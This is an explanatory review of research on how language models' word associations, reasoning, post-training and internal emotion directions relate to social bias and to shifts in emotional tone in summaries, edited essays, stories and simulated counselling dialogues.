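To see whether the scores matter outside the test, Bai and colleagues asked models to make related decisions. In one, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Across the eight models, decisions favoured the stereotype on 19 of the 21 topics, but less strongly than the word associations did.

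The researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in the same prompt so that they could match each association score with a decision. A one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7 (the published coefficient, 0.986, is the natural logarithm of this number). If GPT-4 discriminated half the time at a score of 0, it would do so about 73% of the time at a score of 1.

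The method may partly explain this relationship. GPT-4 could see its own word pairs when it made the decision, and may have chosen to match them. The decisions also used the same themes as the word lists. GPT-4's answers were less biased when the researchers asked about one person at a time instead of asking it to choose between two. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of medical decisions that used the same two tests, likewise reports weaker bias in decisions than in associations, though about 66% of valid decisions were discriminatory. Word association scores can therefore justify checking for unequal treatment, but they don't measure how much there is.

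### What happens when models reason first

If social bias in associations comes from habits of language, reasoning might override it. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated Bai and colleagues' test with and without reasoning. They ran 15 of the stereotypes 50 times each per model and condition. The table shows the average scores.

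| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

With reasoning, bias fell by about two thirds for Claude and GPT but did not change significantly for Gemini or Llama. The Claude result is the most informative because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT, they compared two models, which may also differ in other ways. The GPT averages don't match the paper's scores for individual topics, which average 0.590 without reasoning and 0.192 with it, but the proportional drop is about the same.

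The Llama result is weak evidence about reasoning. Llama had no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to the prompt. But they also instructed the model to include no additional text, which ruled out writing the steps.

Claude's average hides large differences between topics.

| Stereotype | Claude without reasoning | Claude with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.995 | 0.028 |
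| *Black* with guilt | 0.978 | 0.160 |
| *Dark* with unpleasant words | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| *Old* with unpleasant words | 0.904 | 0.887 |
| Men with power | 0.703 | −0.247 |
| *Fat* with unpleasant words | −0.131 | −0.719 |

Reasoning almost removed the career stereotype, left the associations with *dark* and *old* nearly unchanged, and reversed the one about power. For body weight, Claude already leaned slightly against the stereotype, and reasoning made it lean much further. Negative scores like these pull the average towards zero and make the model look more neutral than it is. If we ignore the signs, Claude's average score falls from 0.61 to 0.32 with reasoning, a drop of about half, compared with two thirds when the signs are included.

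### Why the effect seems to be about social values

Reasoning might have reduced the social stereotypes by weakening every association a model has picked up from text. To test this, Apsel and Jones repeated the experiment with Hauser and Schwarz's eight verbs. The models had to write either a verb with positive prosody or one with negative prosody after words such as *joy*, *sunshine*, *greed* and *nightmares*. A model that had learned semantic prosody would tend to pair *joy* with *restore* and *nightmares* with *cause*.

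Without reasoning, the models did so more often than expected by chance. Reasoning did not shrink the effect in any one family of models or overall (*t*(398) = −1.024, *p* = 0.31). Claude and GPT, the two families in which social bias had fallen so much, scored slightly higher with reasoning, though not significantly.

Reasoning did not weaken both kinds of association, as it should have if it weakened associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values the models learned from their developers, who train them to avoid racism and sexism but have no reason to object to pairing *cause* with *nightmares*. The differences between topics fit this explanation. The link between *black* and guilt, a well-known racial stereotype, weakened greatly in Claude and GPT. The associations of *dark* and *light* hardly changed, and these words have many uses unrelated to skin.

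The evidence is limited because the second experiment had only eight verbs, so a difference that is not significant could still be real. Pairing *cause* with *nightmares* is also a sensible answer, so models may still give it after careful thought. Apsel and Jones first checked that the models did not rate the two groups of verbs differently when asked directly, but this check is doubtful for Claude. The published statistic, *t*(6) = 2.782, implies a *p*-value of about 0.03, not the reported 0.069. Claude may therefore have already considered the verbs with positive prosody more pleasant.

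All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. The results still suggest that reasoning can flatten or reverse a model's associations with social groups without affecting the tone of ordinary words.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

The clearest way to study the effect of post-training is to compare a base model, which has learned only from raw text, with the assistant that developers made from it. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Llama 3 70B. In the association task, the model paired *black* and *white* with words about pleasantness, guilt or weapons. In the direct task, it rated how strongly it agreed with statements linking *black* or *white* to those words.

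| | Base model | After post-training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct task: agreed with the stereotype about *black* | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Association task: gave the negative word to *black* | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training almost removed the bias in direct answers, but made it much stronger in word associations. Sun and colleagues suggest that the post-trained model represents *black* and *white* as colours when the context is unclear, so the training against racism has no effect. They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B by taking the model's internal numbers for the words in the association task and copying them into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. This pushed the post-trained model's answer towards colour, but made little difference in the base model.

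They then did the reverse, replacing the numbers for *black* and *white* in the association task with numbers from a prompt that was clearly about race. The share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, so misreading the words as colours seems to explain only part of the bias.

The result may be weaker evidence of racial prejudice than the percentages suggest. *Black* also has negative associations as a colour word, in phrases such as *black magic* and *black market*, and a model that treats it as a colour may be drawing on those. Base models are also worse at following instructions. If the base model sometimes picked words at random, its score would be closer to 50% even if its associations were just as strong.

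### Is there evidence of over-correction?

The usual explanation for why models reverse human associations with religion and sexual orientation is over-correction during post-training. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella proposed this after comparing post-trained models with people, but it remains an inference because they had no associations from the same models before post-training. The base models could already have had the reversed associations, because the training text may express different views from those of the volunteers who supplied the human norms.

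Sun and colleagues report one result that looks more like over-correction. When they replaced *black* and *white* with names that suggest a person's race, such as *DeShawn* and *Jake*, the post-trained model gave the negative word to the Black name in only 38.5% of cases. This is clearly below the unbiased 50%, so the model favoured the Black names. Showing that post-training caused this would require evidence that the base model, given the same names, favoured the white names or at least favoured the Black names less strongly.

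Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may instead amplify biases that appear when a model compares two groups, because developers often have people choose the better of two answers and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. They did not test this hypothesis.

### Post-training, variety and mood

Post-training may also make associations less varied. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked models which colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as *chalk* and *obligation*. They simulated 150 people per model and had each one answer twice, to check whether the simulated people had distinct associations. If they did, one person's two answers should be more alike than two different people's answers.

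No model came close to the variety among real people. Models trained on preferences between answers generally had less variety than similar models without that training. This supports the idea that post-training causes flattening, but only one of the five pairs compared a raw base model with its post-trained version. The other four compared models that could already follow instructions. The result also doesn't show how pleasant or unpleasant the associations are, because colours have no direct emotional score.

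*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) measured emotion directly, though in replies to users instead of word associations. It compared base and post-trained versions of Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the open model OLMo. Each model was given the start of a reply to a difficult question, and the continuation was scored for frustration. The base models showed broadly similar levels of frustration. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When the start of the reply was neutral, post-trained Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

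Soligo and colleagues gave Gemma further training on only 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers, with the calm one marked as better. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. Post-training can therefore change a model's emotional tone a great deal, and the direction depends on what the developer rewards.

Post-training does not always make a model more cheerful. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before it replied to a user. Compared with the base model, the post-trained version had more activity related to *brooding*, *reflective* and *gloomy*, and less related to *playful*, *enthusiastic* and *spiteful*. Both pleasant and hostile excitement had decreased. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same shift affects word associations.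 If it does, it should lower their arousal and might also make them more negative.

### Emotion directions inside models

Sofroniew and colleagues could measure this activity because they had located emotions in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. They first had Claude write about 205,000 short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they then calculated

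emotion vector = average activation in stories about this emotion − average activation across all the emotions

Finally, they removed patterns that also vary in emotionally neutral text. Each emotion vector is a direction in the model's activations, and similar emotions have similar directions.

The main dimension along which the vectors vary corresponds closely to valence, with joy and contentment at one end and fear and sadness at the other. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an older study, positions on this dimension correlated at 0.81 with the human valence ratings. Another dimension correlated at 0.66 with arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports similar valence correlations for two smaller open models, 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 for Apertus-8B. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that the directions were also consistent across datasets and languages.

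Models learn this arrangement from text. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the method to base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

| Model size (parameters) | Valence, base | Valence, post-trained | Arousal, base | Arousal, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
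| 2 billion | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
| 9 billion | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.577 | 0.554 |
| 27 billion | 0.720 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.578 |

Every base model already had the valence dimension. After post-training, the match with human ratings was slightly closer for valence and weaker for arousal, but every change was smaller than 0.15, the minimum Hollowell had set in advance for a meaningful difference. Even the fixed list of numbers that a model stores for each word, before it processes any context, correlated with valence at about 0.5. Post-training therefore seems to change which emotions a model expresses much more than how it organizes them.

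### Do these directions affect what models write?

A correlation with human ratings doesn't show that a model uses the information. To test this, researchers add a vector to the activations while the model is working, which they call steering:

new activation = old activation + strength × emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities using the Elo system from chess. Steering with the vector for *blissful* while Claude read an activity raised that activity's Elo score by 212 points on average, and steering with *hostile* lowered it by 303.

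Steering also changes the tone of generated text. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) tested steering on three small models with 50 neutral prompts. Steering in the positive direction made all three models' output more positive on average, and steering in the opposite direction made it more negative for 70% to 84% of the prompts. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters judged text from a model steered towards joy or anger, and their valence ratings for the two sets did not overlap. But the angry text was barely coherent, scoring 2.43 out of 10 compared with 8.45 for the joyful text. Steering that is too strong can break a model, so it doesn't always show how the model normally works.

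A further risk is that any large change to the activations will alter the output. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) controls for this in some experiments by also steering in random directions. If the valence vector has an effect that random directions don't, that effect is more likely to be related to valence.

None of these experiments used free association, but they suggest how amplification could arise. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated which words each vector makes more or less likely. The vector for *sad* makes *grief*, *tears*, *lonely* and *crying* more likely, and *excited* and *excitement* less likely. If the cue *funeral* activates this vector, many sad words will become more likely at once, and cheerful ones, including antonyms, will become less likely. The responses could then be more negative and less varied than people's. Researchers could test this in an open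 model by weakening the valence direction while collecting associations. If this direction causes amplification, the responses should move closer to human ones.

### The lack of personal experience

The last proposed cause is a lack of emotional experience, the explanation Ciringione and colleagues favour for their simulated students. Galton drew on memories of his boyhood, and a person given the cue *dangerous* might remember a particular dog. A model has no such memories, so it may give more obvious answers.

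Models have no personal memories, which could explain why their associations are less varied than people's. It could also explain some of the amplification, since a lexicon often scores people's personal responses as mild. It does not explain reversals well, because a lack of memories would not shift a model's associations toward the opposite polarity.

The argument is weaker for the average tone of associations. People write about their experiences, and a model can learn from that writing what most people find pleasant or frightening. It can learn that funerals are sad without having attended one. Gemma 2 and Claude arrange emotions by valence much as people do. Whether models feel anything is a separate question, and Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on it.

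The simulated students' profiles included too little about them to show whether the difference comes from missing personal details in the prompt or from the model's lack of experience. A fairer test would give each simulated person a detailed life history. If the model then gave mild and unusual responses as often as people do, the missing details would explain the difference.

A second test would use cues that people also know mainly from text or films, such as *guillotine*, *pirate* and *plague*. If personal experience causes the gap, models and people should agree more closely on these than on equally emotional cues from everyday life, such as *dentist* and *holiday*. An equally large gap for both kinds of cue would count against that explanation.

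## Emotional distortion in longer generated text

People use language models mostly to write, summarize and edit text rather than to free-associate. Models change emotional tone in these tasks too, but the direction varies. AI summaries of news are usually calmer than the articles, while essays edited by models have more emotional words, both positive and negative, than the drafts. Therapy clients simulated by models end up happier than real people in some datasets and much unhappier in others. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model's word associations predict these differences.

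### Measuring a shift in tone

When a text has a source, as a summary does, the simplest measure is

valence shift = mean valence of the output − mean valence of the source

A positive result means that the output is more pleasant. As with word associations, the mean does not measure spread, which needs a separate comparison. In this invented example, a model retells a family story, and each scene has a valence from −1 to 1.

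| | Funeral | Quarrel | Train journey | Reunion | Wedding | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Retelling | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |

The valence shift is 0, but the retelling has lost three quarters of the emotional spread, so the funeral is barely sad and the wedding is barely happy.

Expressing the shift as a percentage of the source's valence can make the mean misleading. A text that goes from 0.01 to 0.10 counts as a rise of 900%, though both versions are nearly neutral, and a few such cases can dominate the mean. *CLEAR* (2025) used this measure for arguments rewritten by Llama 3.1 and found a mean shift of +629% but a median of −15%. The average polarity of the texts fell slightly, from 13.2% to 11.4%, where 0 is neutral.

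Some scoring tools also confuse length with emotion. VADER, a popular program, adds up the scores of a text's emotional words to get a total *x*, then converts it to a number between −1 and 1:

score = *x* ÷ √(*x*² + 15)

A text with a total of 4 scores 0.72. If a model writes twice as much in the same tone, the total is 8 and the score rises to 0.90. Models are often wordier than people, so they can look more emotional by this measure without choosing more emotional words.

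Generated stories and conversations often have no source text, so researchers compare them with texts that people wrote for the same prompt, ideally at a similar length. The result depends on which writers they choose, since professionals and amateurs differ in tone. The spread in emotional tone is also harder to interpret, because the human texts usually have many authors while the model texts all come from one model.

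### Retelling and repeated rewriting

An early study suggested that models favour bad news. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, adapted the telephone game. They had the January 2023 version of ChatGPT summarize a text, then summarize that summary, then summarize the result. They ran five such chains in each of five experiments, using material from earlier studies of people.

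In one story, a girl flies to Australia. The pleasant details include a move to business class, and the unpleasant ones include a neighbour with a nasty cold. ChatGPT kept a larger share of the unpleasant details, by about 12 percentage points. The story also had ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to steal it. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these negatively. In summaries of product reports, the gap in favour of statements about possible injuries was larger, at about 52 points.

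People had shown the same preferences in the earlier studies, so the model resembled humans rather than amplifying their preferences. Most of the change came in the first summary, and the next two steps altered little. The comparison of pleasant and unpleasant details used only one story and a model that is long out of date.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. Each chain started from one of 20 human-written texts. Depending on the chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it.

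Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, quickly fell to almost zero. Rephrasing largely preserved the original mix of pleasant and unpleasant texts, while the two freer tasks made texts more positive.

To estimate where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

valence after 50 steps = *a* + *b* × valence of the original text

If *b* is between −1 and 1, further chains bring every text closer to the same value, *a* ÷ (1 − *b*), which the researchers call an attractor. The strength of the pull is 1 − *b*. For example, if *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5, the attractor is at 0.6. A bleak text at −0.8 becomes happier, reaching −0.1 after one chain and 0.25 after two. A very cheerful text at 0.8 becomes less happy, falling to 0.7 after one chain and then further towards 0.6.

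The experiment had no human chains, so it doesn't show whether people would drift in the same direction. The researchers compared base and post-trained versions of two models and found no clear shift in the attractor for positivity, which counts against the idea that post-training alone makes models' text cheerful. They measured positivity with VADER, and some models lengthened the texts while others shortened them, so differences between models' scores may partly reflect text length.

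### Summaries

The best recent evidence on summaries comes from everyday tools. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets. In February and March 2026, they had the built-in summarizers of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet summarize each article, producing 41,331 summaries. They used automatic classifiers to label the tone of every article and summary.

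| | Articles with this tone: summary has less of it | Articles without it: summary adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Anger fell the most and fear the least. Edge reduced anger in 73% of the angry articles, compared with 53% for Chrome and 42% for Comet. Comet reduced and added fear at almost equal rates (17% and 14%).

In a check of 25 articles and their summaries, the labels agreed with human judgements in 85% of cases for negativity, 80% for anger and 74% for fear. Some apparent shifts are therefore labelling errors, which matters most for fear, where the two rates are closest. Xia and colleagues also had no human-written summaries to compare, which is a larger gap in the evidence. A human editor who cuts an angry column to a few sentences may remove just as much anger.

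In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the most common change in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. It occurred in 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries by GPT-3.5 and the Llama models, and in 21.2% of those by the small Phi-3-mini. Together with the finding that negative news becomes more neutral, this suggests that models flatten both positive and negative text rather than making it more cheerful. Some of this flattening is unavoidable with labels like these, because a review that starts in the most positive category can only stay there or fall.

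Two papers trace the loss of emotion in summaries to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that summaries lose intensifiers and evaluative adjectives as this training proceeds, so a phrase like "deeply concerning" becomes a plain statement of fact. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) attributes much of the loss to KL regularization, a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. This is puzzling, because if the earlier model wrote more emotional summaries, the penalty should help preserve the emotion.

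Emotional shifts are also hard to measure in translation because the source and the output are in different languages. A measured shift may come from the translator or from the tool that scores one of the languages. The same problem affects studies that use translation only to prepare their data, such as those that translate Chinese counselling dialogues into English before labelling their emotions.

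### Editing and suggested replies

Editing produces a different pattern from summarizing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model so they could compare the models' revisions with the students' own.

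The models increased the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%. The authors' own revisions typically changed each emotion category by less than 5%. The models seem to amplify emotion in both directions, which the mean valence alone would largely miss because the two increases partly cancel out.

The figures may overstate how emotional the essays became. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and determiners such as *the* by 25% to 50%. In a 100-word passage with five positive words, deleting 20 pronouns and determiners raises the density of positive words by a quarter, from 5% to 6.25%, without adding any emotion. The models also added many adjectives, so deletion is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But a lexicon may count formal words such as *benefit* or *risk* as emotional even if they stir no emotion in readers.

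Text can contain more emotional words without expressing stronger opinions. In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 69% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those with no firm view may have relied on it more.

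Even very short suggestions can change how people write. Hohenstein, Jung and colleagues (2023, summarized by Bowyer for Cornell University) studied "smart replies", the ready-made responses that messaging apps offer. In two randomized experiments with 1,036 people, using the suggestions increased positive emotional language, and conversation partners judged each other more favourably. But people suspected of using them made a worse impression. The extra positivity reflects both the system and its users, because people chose among the app's suggestions.

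### Stories

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the emotions in a model's fiction change during post-training. It compares human stories with continuations that the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo wrote from the same openings, using the base model and three successive stages of post-training. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from a free online platform. A classifier assigned one emotion to each sentence. The table shows approximate shares for the *New Yorker* stories.

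| | Human | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote with more conflict than people, and the post-trained model wrote with much less. Post-training narrowed the gap between the model and people from 27 points to 12.5 for conflict, and from 12 to 8 for surprise and curiosity. The gap for neutral sentences stayed at 16. Li and colleagues state that post-training left the model further from people on all three measures, but their own figures don't support this.

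The size of the effect depends heavily on which human writing the model is compared with. Conflict, surprise and curiosity made up 41% of the *New Yorker* sentences, but only 26.5% of those in the workshop stories and 23% of those on the online platform. The finished model ended near 20% for all three sources. It lost only about 6 points compared with the platform stories, so a study that used only amateur fiction would have found little flattening.

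It also depends on the model. In Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, post-training lowered the combined share for *New Yorker* stories from 55–68% to 33–39%. This left them 2 to 8 percentage points below the human level, compared with about 21 for OLMo.

Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the first stage of OLMo's post-training, so the model's stories lost tension more than they gained cheerfulness. Other research does find that model stories lean positive. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work in which model stories were uniformly pleasant and low in arousal. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in models' science fiction had more positive relationships with one another than those in human stories, and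 that hostile relationships formed sparser networks. These findings agree most closely with those of Li and colleagues on low arousal.

### Conversations and counselling

Conversations between language models can become too friendly. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that they were significantly more positive than two collections of human chats, with OpenAI's o3 closest to the human data. Positivity was measured with VADER, so longer messages may account for some of the difference.

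Counselling is a harder test, because a realistic patient has to sound distressed. *Introducing CounseLLMe* (De Duro, Improta and Stella, 2025) describes an experiment in which pairs of models played a therapist and a patient with mild depression. GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and the Italian model LLaMAntino generated 400 conversations, half in English and half in Italian, and the English ones were compared with 24 human transcripts. The models were close to people on some emotions, such as trust, which about 20% of their English turns expressed, compared with 24% for people. But anger was largely missing from the simulated patients, while about 10% of human patients' turns expressed it in the middle of sessions.

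A model's emotional tone can change greatly with the language it uses. When Haiku played a therapist in English, it expressed joy or anticipation in a quarter to a half of its turns. With the same instructions in Italian, it focused more on sadness, which appeared in about a quarter of its turns.

*Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares 58 real therapy sessions from public videos with synthetic sessions about similar problems from CACTUS, a dataset in which GPT-4o writes both sides of the conversation. The researchers drew ten separate samples from CACTUS and scored all the sessions with Mohammad's lexicon. In every sample, the synthetic counsellors used more pleasant language than the real ones, and the valence of their language varied less. The paper is inconsistent about clients. It first describes the average valence of real and synthetic clients' language as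 similar, but then reports a significant difference in nine of the ten samples.

In the largest comparison, the results depend heavily on how researchers generate the dialogues. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,300 human peer-support chats with dialogues from nine other sources, most of them fully synthetic. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the emotion of each turn. The last column of the table shows how often a client's tone changed from one turn to the next.

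| | Starts negative | Ends positive | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human peer support | 95.2% | 67.3% | 0.386 |
| PsyChain (several cooperating models) | 96.8% | 88.2% | 0.220 |
| SimPsyDial (based on real requests for help) | 92.4% | 84.2% | 0.330 |
| CACTUS (one model, with a therapy plan) | 95.3% | 78.2% | 0.211 |
| Zero-shot (one model, no plan) | 98.3% | 60.8% | 0.242 |
| PsychEval (based on clinical cases) | 73.3% | 48.0% | 0.508 |
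| Dual Agent (separate client and counsellor) | 97.4% | 19.5% | 0.121 |

In an early version of the two-model setup, without limits on topic or length, only 7.2% of conversations ended positively. A general tendency of models to be too cheerful cannot explain a range from 7% to 88%, but the instructions explain much of it. The plans in CACTUS guide clients towards a healthier way of thinking, and most clients reach it. PsychEval prompts its clients to show resistance and uneven emotions, and they change mood more often than real people do.

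Gong and colleagues also tried to fix the dialogues by describing the desired pattern in the prompt. With GPT-4o, the share of dialogues with positive endings rose from 53% to 58%, closer to the 67% in human dialogues. With 100 conversations per prompt, however, a 5-point difference could easily be chance. Clients also began to recover later, as real clients do.

The prompts had little effect on how clients responded to counsellors. The researchers measured how much a counsellor's emotion helps to predict the client's next level of distress, beyond what the current level predicts. The figure was 0.019 bits for people, 0.001 for GPT-4o with the original prompt and 0.002 with the improved one. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also closed less than 15% of the gap. The human figure is tiny too, so even in real conversations a counsellor's tone predicts very little about the client's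 next turn.

### Why the results point in different directions

Part of the disagreement arises because the tasks change text in different ways. For example, a hotel review might read, "The room was filthy, the receptionist was lovely, and I cried when they lost my father's watch."

| What the model does | Possible result | Effect on tone |
|---|---|---|
| Selects content | The room was filthy and the hotel lost a guest's watch. | More negative |
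| Changes the wording | The room was not clean, the receptionist was polite, and the hotel mislaid a watch. | Flatter |
| Adds an assistant's manner | The original review, followed by "I'm so sorry. I hope your next stay is wonderful!" | More positive words |

In Acerbi and Stubbersfield's study, ChatGPT's summaries tended to leave out the pleasant details. The study measured the share of details kept, so a summary could include every bad event and still describe it calmly. That may be why the result appears to conflict with the calmer news summaries, although the models and source texts also differ.

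Rephrasing leaves little room to change the content, which fits Perez and colleagues' finding that positivity changed least when models were told to rephrase. Open-ended tasks let the model add more of its own material, and in conversation it can also adopt an assistant's encouraging style. In Wang and colleagues' data, one synthetic counsellor exclaimed "Wow! That's amazing progress!", while a real counsellor praised a specific step the client had taken.

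These effects can occur together. A model might drop the praise from a review, soften the complaints and add a friendly closing line, leaving the average valence unchanged. Separate scores for the details the model kept, their wording and any added sentences would show each change.

### Do word associations predict the tone of text?

Research on social bias gives reasons to doubt that a quick association test can show how a model will write. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared bias in word embeddings with bias in systems that used them, for tasks such as detecting hate speech. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable correlation that held for all tasks and languages. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) likewise found that the two kinds of measure did not necessarily agree in 19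 more recent language models.

Both studies predate today's chatbots, but newer results also show a gap between associations and other behaviour. Bai and colleagues found weaker bias in decisions than in associations, and Sun and colleagues found that post-training reduced bias in direct answers but increased it in associations.

No published study appears to have tested the link for valence. In the nearest work, De Duro and colleagues analysed the words around *feel* in their counselling dialogues, using a text-based version of the forma mentis network in which links come from grammar and synonyms instead of free association. GPT-3.5's simulated patients expressed less sadness around this word than human patients did. Yet in the 2023 study of school subjects, GPT-3.5 answered *math* with words such as *dreadful* and *overwhelming*. The topics and prompts of the two studies were too different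 for a proper comparison.

A proper test would compare how the model differs from people in word association with how it differs from them in writing. The model's raw valence scores in the two tasks would correlate across topics even if its distortions were unrelated, because any competent model gives sadder associations for *funeral* than for *holiday* and also writes sadder text about funerals. In this invented example, valence runs from −1 to 1, and each gap is the model's value minus the human one.

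| | Associations: model | Associations: people | Gap | Text: model | Text: people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *funeral* | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| *exam* | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| *holiday* | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The model's associations and texts rank the topics in the same order but distort their emotional tone in opposite directions. The associations exaggerate how unpleasant funerals are, while the texts understate it. Using the associations to predict how the model distorts text would therefore give the wrong direction.

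Llama 3.1 8B would be a practical model to start with, because its associations for thousands of cues are already public. Researchers would need to collect short texts on a few hundred of those cues from both the model and people, and score them all with the same human lexicon. Running the test with both a plain writing prompt and a chatbot-style request would show whether an assistant's manner hides a link that exists without it.
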